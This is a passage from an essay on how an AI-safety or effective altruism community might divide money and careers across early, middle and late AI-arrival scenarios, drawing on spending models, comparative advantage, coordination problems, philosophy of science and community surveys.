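Ord thought that growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much now as later, but he still wanted some specific research early on. It could show whether a risk was credible and give the subject academic standing. It would also help attract supporters, because a movement that stays abstract for long is very hard to maintain. Such side benefits are one reason the technical project in the opening table could be worth 4 units even if the danger comes late.

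Ord was writing when surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, and his advice depends heavily on that timeline. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, which is close to his hundredfold return, but grows by only 73% in three years. A community preparing for 2029 therefore mostly can't follow his order of work, though one that still expects several decades can. For the same reason, the opening table lists field-building as worth six times as much in the late scenario as in the early one.

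### Models of when to spend

Several models have tried to quantify the choice between acting now and saving resources. One of the earlier ones, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, produced low spending rates. If AI was likely to arrive within about a decade, donors did best to spend 5% of their money a year for that decade, and 1% to 2% a year afterwards if it still hadn't come. If the median date was a century away, they did best to spend nothing for 50 years. According to *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the model assumes that donors act together, choose a spending rate once every ten years, and value whatever money they have left after AI arrives.

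The 2022 model by Cook and Corlouer is more detailed. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns a return, which starts at 20% a year and falls to 8.5%. Research can become outdated, and influence becomes more expensive as more people compete for it. Both contribute to preparedness, *S*, which determines the chance of success if AI arrives at that moment:

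chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*l*(*S* − *S*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>)

*S*<sub>0</sub> is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and *l* determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. The model multiplies the chance of success in each year by the probability that AI arrives that year, adds up the results, and searches for the spending plan with the highest total. It also discounts later success by about 2% a year to allow for other catastrophes. The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

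| Difficulty of making AI go well | AI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

If a problem is harder, a funder that expects AI around 2030 should spend faster, because saving would leave no time to use the money. A funder that expects AI around 2050 should instead spend more slowly, so that it can later afford enough work to reach the steep part of the curve.

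Cook and Corlouer thought the community was spending at most 3% a year. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best plan raised the discounted chance of success, compared with a fixed rate of 4%, by about 39% if AI was expected around 2030 and by 12% if it was expected around 2050. These gains are proportional, so 39% would turn a 10% chance into about 14%.

The model can also include a "fire alarm", a period just before AI arrives when the funder knows it is coming. If the funder could spend 10% of its money during a six-month alarm, its score was 36% higher than with no alarm. If it could spend 20% during a year-long alarm, its score was 56% higher. The exact gains are doubtful, because the model's treatment of spending after the alarm depends on the unit used to count money, which should make no difference. But they show that an accurate last-minute signal could be valuable to a funder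 with money in reserve. Perhaps surprisingly, the alarm also made it best to spend faster beforehand.

Neither 5% nor 35% is a reliable guide to what a funder should do now. Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he thought about each of his estimates for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer. They thought the model's greatest weakness was its poor treatment of research by outsiders. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AI, and it gives no value to money left over afterwards, which is one reason its rates are so much higher than the earlier model's.

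Money is easy to move between scenarios, but a funder that plans to hold it for ten years also has to consider the risk of losing it. Cook had estimated the effective altruism community's wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed the month after Cook's model appeared.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the same trade-off inside an AI company. The developer can pause for as long as its 12-month lead over competitors lasts and move its research computing to safety. During the pause, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. Pausing later would let the developer use stronger AI for the research, but would leave it less protected until then. In the model, waiting is better only if stronger AI makes the research more productive and knowledge from an early pause loses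 much of its value. Even a threefold rise in research productivity over the period did not change the best time to start. The model covers computing power rather than careers, but its results suggest that expecting better tools is a weak reason to postpone work that keeps its value.

### When to change the mix

New evidence should change the mix if it makes different projects the best ones, by a large enough margin to outweigh what is lost in switching. In the opening table, field-building stays ahead of technical research when the chance of early AI rises from 30% to 40%, but at 60% technical research leads by 7.6 to 6.

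Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, tested this with the spending model by comparing a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder that was almost certain of the later forecast, then learned that the earlier one was right, could raise its score by 35% to 40% by changing its spending. In the reverse case, the gain was about 20%. But when the funder's credence moved by less than ten percentage points, changing the plan gained little or nothing. People should therefore look hard for evidence that could overturn their view, and not worry much about small revisions.

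Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to choose some of that evidence in advance. If AI systems become able to complete several-week software projects on their own, or automate more than half of AI research, planners should revisit any assumption that AI will come late. The response also depends on the policy. Security measures should follow demonstrated abilities, because a system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for visible changes in employment before helping displaced workers, but the programmes take years to build, so that work has to begin before the job losses.

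They also warn against making such triggers automatic. AI has already passed many thresholds people once thought remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. People also disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives. For example, Greenblatt saw AI systems finish long software projects, but the results were easy to check, so one planner could say the software trigger had fired and another could deny it. Triggers work better when planners use them to prompt a review of the plan than when they decide the response in advance.

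People who switch fields lose productive time before they become useful in the new one. The table shows how many times as valuable per year the new work must be for switching to be worthwhile, assuming they achieve nothing while they retrain.

| Years left before AI arrives | Six months to retrain | Two years to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3 |

If AI is coming sooner than expected, early work is more valuable, but people who retrain have less time to use their new skills. Someone who can switch in six months should often do so, while someone who needs two years to retrain when AI is three years away should usually stay and look for ways to make their present work useful sooner.

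The table also depends on the forecast not changing back. Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and then earlier again since early 2025. A researcher who needed two years to retrain and started over after each change would never have finished. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about governments, whose research programmes and training schemes take years to produce results and lose much of their value if funding stops and starts with each forecast.

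A community can change how it divides its effort without moving many people if it redirects new members and money first. Suppose 30 of its 100 members work on early AI, 20 people join each year, and new evidence raises the ideal share for early AI to 45%. If every newcomer works on early AI, the community reaches that share in about 16 months, and nobody has to retrain. Uncommitted money can move even faster. If the evidence reverses after six months, only ten newcomers will have chosen their field because of the earlier evidence.

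## How individuals choose within a shared portfolio

Each of those newcomers has only one career. A community that wants 45% of its effort on early AI can have 45 of every 100 members specialize in it, rather than have every member spend 45% of their week on it. Specializing usually achieves more, because nobody has to keep up with two subjects and people improve with practice. Benjamin Todd's *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?* (2017) compares this to building software. One person who tried to learn engineering, management and marketing probably wouldn't get far. A team of specialists would have to share the profits, but the profits would be much larger.

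A well-balanced community can therefore consist almost entirely of people who each specialise in one scenario. Each member still has to decide which one, usually without a planner to tell them.

### The argument for backing one cause

In the Slate column *Giving your all*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued that small donors who care only about the people they help should give everything to one charity. A few thousand dollars for famine relief leaves the problem almost exactly as large as before, so if hunger was the best cause for a donor's first $100, it is still the best cause for the second. Investing is different because an ordinary investor may want only a few thousand dollars of technology shares and should then buy something else.

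As a test, Landsburg imagines someone who plans to give $100 to the aid agency CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If she hears that Landsburg has just given $100 to CARE, she probably won't skip her own gift to CARE and give to the cancer society instead. But her own $100 does no more to solve the problem than his, so it gives her no better reason to switch to the cancer society.

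The mathematics is short. Suppose three causes have already received *x*, *y* and *z*, and a donor divides a fixed budget into gifts of Δ*x*, Δ*y* and Δ*z*. If *U* measures the good that the final totals do, then for small gifts:

*U*(*x* + Δ*x*, *y* + Δ*y*, *z* + Δ*z*) ≈ *U*(*x*, *y*, *z*) + *U*<sub>*x*</sub>Δ*x* + *U*<sub>*y*</sub>Δ*y* + *U*<sub>*z*</sub>Δ*z*

*U*<sub>*x*</sub> is the marginal return in the first cause, and likewise for the others. The right-hand side is largest when the whole budget goes to the cause with the highest marginal return.

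The same reasoning applies to careers. The first section's community of 100 has 20 people on early AI instead of the ideal 30. The early scenario has a probability of 30%, the stakes are equal and returns are logarithmic. If the other 80 people work on late AI, one more researcher is worth 0.3 ÷ 20 = 0.015 on early work and 0.7 ÷ 80 = 0.009 on late work. After somebody joins the early group, the next researcher there is worth 0.3 ÷ 21, or about 0.014, so early work is still better. It would take about 14 recruits to make the two equal. A single newcomer should therefore work only on early AI, even though the community should do more late work than early work.

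The argument fails for anyone whose contribution is large enough to change the ranking. A funder who could hire 50 people would want a total of 45 people working on early AI and 105 on late AI, so it should hire 25 for each. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* lists this exception for very large gifts and very small charities. It can also apply to a single researcher working on a scenario that only two or three people in the world are studying.

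Uncertainty about which cause is best doesn't weaken the argument for giving to only one charity. As *The one charity theorem* explains, donors can include all their doubts in their estimate of each marginal return, and one estimate will still almost certainly be the highest. Salmon's better objection, in *On giving to charity*, is that donors don't have a fixed budget. Someone who gives $100 to each of two charities might not have given $200 to either. This matters less for careers, since people can't add a second full year of work when another cause appeals to them.

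The mathematics also treats *x*, *y* and *z* as fixed, so a gift to one cause doesn't change what anyone else gives. This assumption is less visible, but it causes the most trouble inside a community. It is reasonable for a stranger sending a cheque to CARE, but much less so for colleagues who all read the same job advertisements.

### Single-player thinking

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* is co-founder Todd's fullest account of the problem. It describes single-player thinking as choosing an action on the assumption that everyone else's actions will stay the same. Suppose a research institute is $100,000 short. A donor who thinks this way may count the whole benefit of filling the gap as their own, even though other donors would probably fill it eventually. A donor who notices this may instead decide that their gift would achieve nothing, but that would ignore what the other donors could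 do with the money they save and the time the institute's leaders would otherwise spend raising funds.

80,000 Hours suggests adding up three parts:

impact = value of the opportunity − the part that would have happened anyway + value of what others do with the resources this frees

For example, suppose each dollar brings 10 units of benefit at the institute and 8 at the next best project, and there is an 80% chance that somebody else would otherwise fill the institute's gap. If that person would spend the freed money on something also worth 8 units a dollar, giving to the institute is worth 10 − 0.8 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4 units a dollar, slightly more than giving to the next best project. A donor who ignored the freed money would compare 2 with 8 and wrongly choose the next best project. But if the other person would spend the money on something worth only 1 unit a dollar, the total falls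 to 2.8, and the next best project is the right choice. Single-player thinking therefore does little harm when people's aims are unrelated, but the harm grows as their aims become more alike.

People can make the same mistake when choosing careers. In its early years, 80,000 Hours encouraged people to ask whether somebody else would take a job if they didn't. Many concluded that a charity could always hire another applicant, so they should earn money to donate instead. Todd apologised for this in his talk and said he wanted to "stamp it out". Many charities had struggled to fill their posts, and some had donors willing to pay for anyone good enough, so a job that someone turned down often stayed empty. Even where there was a second applicant, taking the job freed that applicant for another one, which might free a third person, and so on until someone filled a job that nobody would otherwise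 have done. Todd had seen someone decline a post because they thought they were replaceable, and the charity then hired someone away from a similarly important role.

Todd's main evidence for how much employees are worth is a survey that asked 12 organisations how large an annual donation they would accept in place of a recent hire. Most of the figures were higher than people could afford to give. He acknowledged that organisations may exaggerate. They have an interest in encouraging applicants and lose nothing by naming a large sum.

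The credit that organisations claim can also add up to more than they achieved together. 80,000 Hours imagines one organisation that researches charities and another that promotes the research. Together they raise $10 that neither could raise alone. Each spends $6 and can truthfully claim that the $10 would not have been raised without its work, so both look worth funding. But their supporters have spent $12 to raise $10. When two projects depend on each other this closely, funders should judge them as one.

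### The portfolio approach for one person

80,000 Hours recommends a three-step procedure and credits Cotton-Barratt for the name "portfolio approach". Members list the best opportunities open to the whole community, work out the ideal way to assign people to them, and then ask what each of them can do to bring the community closer to that ideal. In his 2017 talk, Cotton-Barratt framed the last step as each person asking how the community's current work differs from the ideal portfolio and where their own comparative advantage lies.

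In the community of 100, early AI is ten people short, which answers the first question. This doesn't mean that any particular person working on late AI should move. The second question is what distinguishes the ten who should move from the seventy who should stay.

Todd thinks answering these questions should lead people to specialise more. Someone who takes everyone else's work as fixed will tend to value flexibility, because it lets them fill whatever gap is left, but if everyone stays flexible, the community has many generalists and no experts. 80,000 Hours admits it contributed to this by encouraging people to gain widely useful skills, for example in consulting. It now suggests going one or two steps further towards specialisation, such as by spending several more years on training. That advice suits someone preparing for a late scenario better than someone preparing for an AI that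 may arrive in 2028.

Greg Lewis, a doctor, thought AI might be a more important risk than pandemics. He still chose to work on pandemics, partly because the community had few people with medical training. Someone who looked only for the most important problem might have told him to retrain in machine learning.

Finding things out is also more valuable in a group, because a discovery that would change one person's plans can redirect thousands of people. 80,000 Hours suggests, as a very rough rule, that a community should put 5% to 30% of its resources into research and experiments that tell it what to do. In a community of 3,000, that would be 150 to 900 people, and 80,000 Hours thinks the actual number is lower.

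All this assumes that others will respond. If nobody is willing to change jobs, the best choice is whatever single-player thinking recommends. In real communities some people will change jobs and others won't, and 80,000 Hours accepts that many worthwhile exchanges will never happen. Someone considering a less suitable post to free a colleague should therefore first find out whether the colleague would move.

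### Comparative advantage

Cotton-Barratt explained comparative advantage using Harry, Hermione and Ron from the Harry Potter books. They must split three tasks, one each, and Hermione is best at all three. The scores below are invented. Task E is for an early scenario, M for a middle one and L for a late one.

| | E | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Harry | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Ron | 6 | 5 | 1 |

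If Hermione does what she is best at, she takes E. Harry then takes M, his better remaining option, and Ron is left with L. The total is 10 + 5 + 1 = 16, the lowest of the six possible arrangements. The highest is 22, with Hermione on L, Harry on E and Ron on M. Although L is Hermione's weakest task, she loses only 2 points by moving there from E, while Harry would lose 6 and Ron 5.

A coordinator could get the same result without giving orders, by asking everyone to subtract 4 points from E and 2 from M because other people could make good use of those places. Hermione's scores for E, M and L would then be 6, 7 and 8, so she would choose L. Harry's would be 5, 3 and 3, so he would choose E, and Ron's would be 2, 3 and 1, so he would choose M. The deductions work like prices, and a person considering a popular job can make a similar adjustment by asking how much the place would be worth to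 the next best applicant.

The best arrangement doesn't depend on precise scores. Hermione should do L as long as she would score more than 5 on it. At 4, she should do M instead and leave L to Ron, for a total of 19. Her score could fall that low if she disliked the work so much that she did it badly. The scores should therefore account for motivation, and people shouldn't accept a job they would hate simply because a comparison of skills favors it.

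80,000 Hours began with this kind of arrangement. Todd and a man called Matt were considering working there. Matt could earn much more elsewhere, so he took a job elsewhere and became one of the organisation's largest early donors while Todd ran it. The organisation would not have existed if both had taken jobs to earn money, and they would have struggled to raise funds if both had worked for it.

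In a community of thousands, nobody can fill in the whole table. Todd advises asking the people who do the hiring how one compares with other candidates. Surveys of which skills are common and which are scarce can also help, but what matters is who will have those skills several years from now. Being better at research than the public is a poor guide when half the community is good at research. Cotton-Barratt advised people to check with others whether they could seriously become professional safety researchers, because confidence varies widely between people. He expected that most people he was advising could not, and that they could support the portfolio by giving money or building institutions.

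### When everyone sees the same gap

People who share an aim and have good information can still divide their work badly if they decide separately. In the community of 100, suppose 40 of the 80 people on late AI could move to early AI equally easily. Each of them reads that early AI is ten people short and correctly calculates that one more person would do more good there. If all 40 move, early AI will have 60 people instead of the 30 it needs, and the shortage of ten will have become a surplus of 30.

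The table shows how far each rule leaves the community from its best possible score, counting the original shortfall as 100.

| Rule | People on early AI afterwards | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 20 | 100 |
| All 40 move at once | 60 | 650 |
| They decide in turn | 30 | 0 |
| Each moves with a probability of 1/4 | Usually 27 to 33 | About 6 |
| The same, but 80 people follow the rule | Usually 36 to 44 | About 87 |

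Taking turns works if everyone can see the current count, as in the earlier example of ten people choosing in order, but it is slow. If each decision takes a month to become visible, ten moves take most of a year, which is too long for a three-year scenario. The order also affects who moves and how many points the group earns. When Harry, Hermione and Ron each take their best remaining task in turn, they reach 22 points only if Harry goes first, Ron second and Hermione last.

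People can coordinate faster by announcing their plans. Forty people can say they are considering a move to fill the same gap, see that only ten are needed, and compare what each would give up. But all forty may see the long list and withdraw, leaving the gap unfilled. Closing the list at ten names would prevent this, as would letting someone they all trust choose the ten. Announcements also have to be reliable. People with a common aim have little reason to bluff, but they often announce career changes they never make.

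People who each move with a set probability don't need to communicate. Each of the 40 in effect rolls a four-sided die and moves on a one. On average ten people move, and chance errors largely cancel out in a group of that size, but not in a group of two. If two people face one vacancy and each moves with a probability of one half, exactly one of them moves only half the time, so they should talk to each other.

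The rule also depends on a good estimate of how many others are following it. If 80 people roll the die instead of 40, about 20 move and the community ends up little better off than before. Someone who doesn't know the number should lean towards a low probability and reassess later, because running a second round after too few moves is easier than having people retrain twice after too many. The rule also doesn't account for comparative advantage unless people who are well suited to early work give themselves a higher probability.

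### Members who want different things

Now suppose two groups disagree about the ideal mix. The first cares most about preventing an AI takeover, and the second about who holds power afterwards. Each group has ten units of work. A unit spent on a group's favourite project is worth 3 to that group and nothing to the other. A unit spent on a shared project, such as training officials who understand AI, is worth 2 to both. The table shows the value to the first group, then to the second.

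| | Second group works on the shared project | Second group works on its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| First group works on the shared project | 40 / 40 | 20 / 50 |
| First group works on its favourite | 50 / 20 | 30 / 30 |

Each group gains 10 by working on its favourite project, whatever the other group does. But if both do so, each gets 30 instead of the 40 it would get if they cooperated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by not cooperating, though both would be better off if both cooperated. The groups here are completely unselfish, and they free-ride on each other's contributions to the shared project only because they disagree about what does the most good.

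Two groups gain from cooperating if each values a unit of shared work more than half as much as a unit of its favourite work. If the favourite were worth 5 instead of 3, each group would do better working separately. With five groups of equal size, the threshold falls from a half to a fifth, so the possible gain increases with the number of groups. Agreements also become harder to keep, because it is less obvious who has broken them.

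Groups that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate. 80,000 Hours describes tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1980, in which computer programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma. The most successful program cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Its opponents' moves were fully visible, but two research groups may argue for years about whether each is doing its part.

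Gap-filling can also shift effort in ways that a smaller group never intended. Suppose a large group has 80 units of work and wants 60% of all work to be on early AI. Alone, it would put 48 units into early AI and 32 into late AI. A smaller group then adds 20 units, all on late AI, because it wants 80% of the work there. The large group responds by moving 12 of its own units from late AI to early AI, which brings the total back to 60/40. The smaller group's 20 units have therefore increased work on late AI by only 8 units and work on early AI by 12. To avoid this, the smaller group can choose late projects that the large group would never have supported, or get the large group to agree in advance not to withdraw work from late AI.

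Donors can also free-ride by waiting. Each donor may hope that somebody else will fund a project first, knowing that they can fill the gap later. The project then spends months raising money it could have had at once. 80,000 Hours recommends that interested donors each pay a share proportional to their annual giving. For a $100,000 gap, donors who give $1 million, $600,000 and $400,000 a year would pay $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000. Alternatively, a donor who finds something clearly good enough can fund it straight away without comparing it to every other option. Both rules limit how much one donor gives, partly so that a project doesn't depend too heavily on one supporter.

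Some disagreements can be settled with little loss. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a person who values option A at 10 units and option B at 11, while others in the community value them at 30 and 10. It advises the person to take option A. They lose 1 unit by their own estimate, the others gain 20 by theirs, and the others' enthusiasm is some evidence that A is better than the person thought. The advice is much less convincing when the person values B at 50. A researcher who is nearly alone in taking a scenario seriously may be the only one preparing for it, and a habit of compromise would remove the kind of work that a portfolio needs.

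### How scientists divide their labour

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem as the division of cognitive labour. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide itself between rival theories or methods. If every scientist works on the method the evidence favours, nobody works on the other, which may turn out to be the right one. He argued that scientists who want credit can divide their labour better than scientists who care only about backing the theory most likely to be true.

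A small model in the style of Kitcher's shows why. Suppose 100 scientists want to solve one problem, and at most one of two methods can work. With *n* people, the better method has a success chance of 60% × *n* ÷ (*n* + 20). The weaker one has half that chance with the same number of people. If a method succeeds, the scientists working on it share the credit equally.

| Division between the methods | Chance of solving the problem |
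|---|---|
| Everyone on the better method | 50% |
| Where credit-seekers settle, about 73/27 | 64.3% |
| The best division, about 62/38 | 65.0% |

If all 100 scientists use the better method, each can expect 0.5% of the credit. The first to switch to the weaker method can expect 1.4%, because nobody else is there to share it. Scientists keep switching until the expected shares are equal, with about 73 on the better method and 27 on the weaker one. They get nearly all the benefit of a good division without aiming for one. They fall short of the best division because each chooses by the average credit per person, not by how much one more person adds to the community's chance of success.

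In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defended the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. A second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, though the custom can seem unfair to a team that finishes a week later. Suppose two programmes have independent chances of success of 60% and 30%. If every successful team gets credit, the stronger programme's expected reward is twice the weaker one's. If only the first gets credit, and each is equally likely to be first when both succeed, their expected rewards are 51% and 21% of the credit. The stronger programme's expected reward is then about 2.4 times the weaker one's, so it draws more people. Strevens argued that this brings the division of labour closer to what society needs than rewarding every success would.

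Work on possible futures resembles Kitcher's case in that only one scenario will occur and effort on each has diminishing returns, but credit is a much weaker guide to choosing what to work on. When a catastrophe doesn't happen, it is often impossible to tell whose work prevented it, or whether it would have happened without that work. People who prepared for a scenario that never arrived may get no credit, even if their choice was sensible. Competition to be first also encourages scientists to keep their plans secret, while a community trying to correct its mix of work needs them to announce those plans. Funders can provide some of the missing incentive by paying more for work on neglected scenarios, but they have to know which scenarios are neglected.

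Both models assume that scientists know each method's prospects and how many people are already working on it. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg relaxed these assumptions in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2011). In their simulations, the original models' results were not very robust, and under some conditions the opposite occurred.

Weisberg and Muldoon had already built a different kind of model in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). Each point on a simulated landscape stands for one approach to a topic, and its height stands for how significant the findings would be. Scientists move around the landscape and see only nearby approaches. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried with success, while "mavericks" avoid those others have tried. Weisberg and Muldoon found that mavericks discovered much more than followers,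 and that adding some mavericks made the followers more productive.

In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson identified serious errors behind this result and showed that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. They argued that the model had not established any benefit from mixing the two types. They also found that learning from others can be less useful than it seems on more complicated landscapes.

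Johanna Thoma's *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2015) made a different criticism of the original model, that it gave no real reason to divide labour because a community of only mavericks would do best. She thought this resulted from implausible assumptions, such as letting scientists move only to neighbouring approaches. In her own model, a mixture of people who explore and people who develop what others have found did better, as long as they could change topics fairly freely and knew something about work unlike their own.

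The simulations are too abstract to show how many mavericks a community preparing for AI should have, but Thoma's two conditions apply directly to a person choosing between scenarios. Someone whose ten closest colleagues include five who work on the early-AI scenario could easily conclude that it already has more than enough people, even though only 20 people in the whole community work on it and it needs ten more.

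## How a community can estimate the best mix

The example gave both numbers needed to find the ten-person gap, but a real community has to count the people working on early AI and estimate how many there should be. In his 2017 talk, Cotton-Barratt proposed that members make the estimate together. They would discuss how probable each scenario is, how much leverage they have over it and how fast returns diminish, and then work out the ideal portfolio. Each person would then look for a gap to fill. He gave no worked example, but a community can use the formulas for dividing effort to do the calculation.

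### From scenarios to a target

Members first have to agree on the scenarios and the event that defines them. For example, a community of 100 people might choose the full automation of AI research as the event, with three scenarios in which it happens early, in a middle period or late. After discussion, they might settle on credences of 30%, 40% and 30%.

To estimate leverage, they ask what a year of work would achieve in each scenario, assuming that scenario comes about and all three have received the same amount of work. They estimate 2 units for the early scenario, 1 for the middle and 0.5 for the late. Assuming equal amounts of work keeps them from counting neglectedness twice. Multiplying credence by leverage gives weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.15.

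That leaves *k*, how fast marginal returns fall. The members can't agree on it, so they calculate the best split for three values and compare the results with a count of who is doing what.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split if *k* = 0.5 (square root) | 66 | 29 | 4 |
| Best split if *k* = 1 (logarithmic) | 52 | 35 | 13 |
| Best split if *k* = 2 | 43 | 35 | 22 |
| People now | 30 | 30 | 40 |

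Whatever the value of *k*, people should move from the late scenario to the early one, and the middle scenario already has about the right number. How many should move is much less certain, since the early scenario needs 13 more people in one case and 36 in another. The community could move 13 people and then reassess.

### Forecasts and guesses

Of the three inputs, the timing of AI's arrival is the best supported, because forecasters publish predicted dates and check one another's work. Estimates of leverage and diminishing returns are still mostly guesses, as they were in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report.

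The project that followed his 2015 report was meant to improve on this. According to the abstract on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, the researchers planned to model the benefit of extra resources for AI safety. Their scenarios would differ in when human-level AI arrived, how it was designed and whether better systems quickly superseded the first one. They would take the probabilities of different dates from existing forecasts, estimate nearsightedness from past predictions, and obtain other inputs through expert elicitation, which means questioning specialists in a structured way. They would then combine everything into a joint probability distribution and advise the AI safety community and policymakers.

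A joint distribution records which values tend to occur together, and ignoring this can distort the answer. Suppose there is an even chance that today's methods nearly suffice for advanced AI. Early AI would then be 80% likely, but so many companies would reach it at once that a year of work would achieve only 1 unit. If AI instead needs a breakthrough, early AI is only 20% likely, but a year of work with the one company that makes the breakthrough would achieve 4 units. Either way, the expected value of early work is 0.8 units. Averaging the probabilities and the leverage separately gives 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 units, which is over 50% too high.

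Cotton-Barratt had been researching portfolios for two or three years when he gave a talk in 2017. He showed a chart of machine learning researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. He also explained why leverage and diminishing returns mattered, but gave no figures for either.

A community can avoid part of the difficulty by asking a narrower question. Members may not know the total value of work on early AI, but they may have an opinion on whether the next recruit would do more good there or on late AI. If they think the next recruit is worth *m* times as much on early AI, counting the chance that each scenario occurs, then:

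best ratio of early to late workers = *m*<sup>1/*k*</sup> × present ratio

With 20 people on early AI, 80 on late AI and *m* = 3, early AI should have 43 people under logarithmic returns, 69 under square-root returns and 30 if *k* is 2. Whether early AI should gain or lose people depends only on whether *m* is above or below 1. People get practice at such comparisons through hiring and funding, though they have to repeat the comparisons as the numbers change.

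### Combining different opinions

Members will disagree, so the community has to decide what to average. Suppose only two scenarios are possible, the stakes are equal in both, and two members give the first scenario credences of 90% and 50%. They could each work out their preferred split of effort and average the results, or they could average their credences to 70% and work out one split from that.

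| Returns | Share from averaging the preferred splits | Share from averaging the credences |
|---|---|---|
| Square root (*k* = 0.5) | 74% | 84% |
| Logarithmic (*k* = 1) | 70% | 70% |
| *k* = 2 | 62.5% | 60% |

A community can average its members' credences in a scenario and then calculate the best share of work for it, or calculate each member's preferred share and then average those. Under logarithmic returns, both methods give the same answer because the best share equals the credence. Under square-root returns, they can give different answers. Suppose one member has 90% credence in the scenario and another has 50%. The first wants 99% of the work on it and the second wants 50%, which averages 74%. Averaging their credences first gives 70%, for which the best share is 84%.

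If the members trust each other equally and accept 70% as their joint best estimate, the 84% split is better because it gives the highest expected benefit at that credence. But the 74% split loses less than 1% of that benefit, so the members would probably gain more from discussing why one of them said 90% than from arguing about the order of averaging.

With another method, the order never matters. The two members express their credences as odds, 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, multiply them and take the square root, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. Under square-root returns, a credence of 75% calls for putting 90% of the work into the scenario, and combining the members' preferred splits in the same way also gives 90%. But this method gives extreme opinions a lot of weight. If one member gives a scenario no chance, the community's credence in it falls to zero, whatever everyone else thinks.

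The example of the two routes to AI also applies when members disagree about both leverage and credence. If each member's estimates of the two belong to a consistent picture of how AI will develop, it is better to multiply them for each member and then average the products. Averaging credence and leverage separately makes more sense if one member knows about forecasting and another about lobbying, because each number can then come mainly from the person who understands it.

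### Asking leaders for the answer

In most attempts, communities skip these steps and ask people directly for the ideal split. Effective altruists have done this several times, though for causes such as AI and global health rather than for early and late AI.

Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who help run the movement. On average, they wanted 45% of its resources over the next five years to go to longtermist causes (those that aim to improve the very long-term future), 24% to animals and 23% to people alive now. In answer to a more detailed question, they gave 27% to AI safety, 16% to global health, 15% to farm animal welfare and 8% to pandemic preparedness.

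Individual answers varied widely around the averages, from about 5% to 45% for AI safety and from about 25% to 80% for longtermist causes. Respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, and several said they might have answered differently with more time. Rethink Priorities also cautioned that the organisers had chosen whom to invite with the movement's brand and funding decisions in mind.

The wider membership leans less towards the long term. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people. On average, they gave longtermist causes 35%, people alive now 37%, animals 24% and everything else 10% (the published averages add up to slightly more than 100%). Respondents' engagement in the movement predicted their priorities far better than their demographics did, and highly engaged members gave the long term 39%.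 That could mean people change their minds as they learn more, or that those who disagree lose interest and leave. Only the first would be a reason to give the engaged members' answers more weight.

Two leaders can agree on the ideal split of effort and still recommend opposite changes because they have different impressions of the current split, as a comment on *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* pointed out. Anyone running such a survey should therefore ask about the ideal split and measure the current one separately. Rethink Priorities' *2022 Effective Animal Advocacy Forum Survey* also asked how likely it was that some area deserving over a fifth of animal advocacy funding was getting too little. On average, respondents put the chance at about 60%.

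### Counting what people actually do

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) compared a survey of leaders with an estimate of actual spending and work in 2019. Spending was about $416 million, of which 44% went to global health and 10% to AI. Most of these figures came from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell records, and the rest were rough guesses.

People were spread across causes quite differently from money. About 2,300 people were as involved as those who gave themselves the top engagement score in the movement's own survey. This group did only 6% of its work on global health and 18% on AI. To combine work with money, 80,000 Hours guessed that a year of work was worth $100,000, and warned that this could be wrong by a factor of ten. The table repeats the calculation at both extremes. Its last column covers building the movement, research on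 which causes matter most, and work on improving people's reasoning.

| Assumed value of a year of work | AI | Global health | The movement and its methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 42% | 8% |
| $100,000 | 13% | 30% | 18% |
| $1 million | 17% | 11% | 33% |
| Leaders' ideal, 2020 | 28% | 9% | 23% |

AI falls well short of the leaders' ideal in every row, so that conclusion is fairly safe. Global health is above the ideal in every row, but only slightly at $1 million a year. The last column is far below the ideal at one extreme and above it at the other, so we can't tell from this count whether the movement was spending enough on itself.

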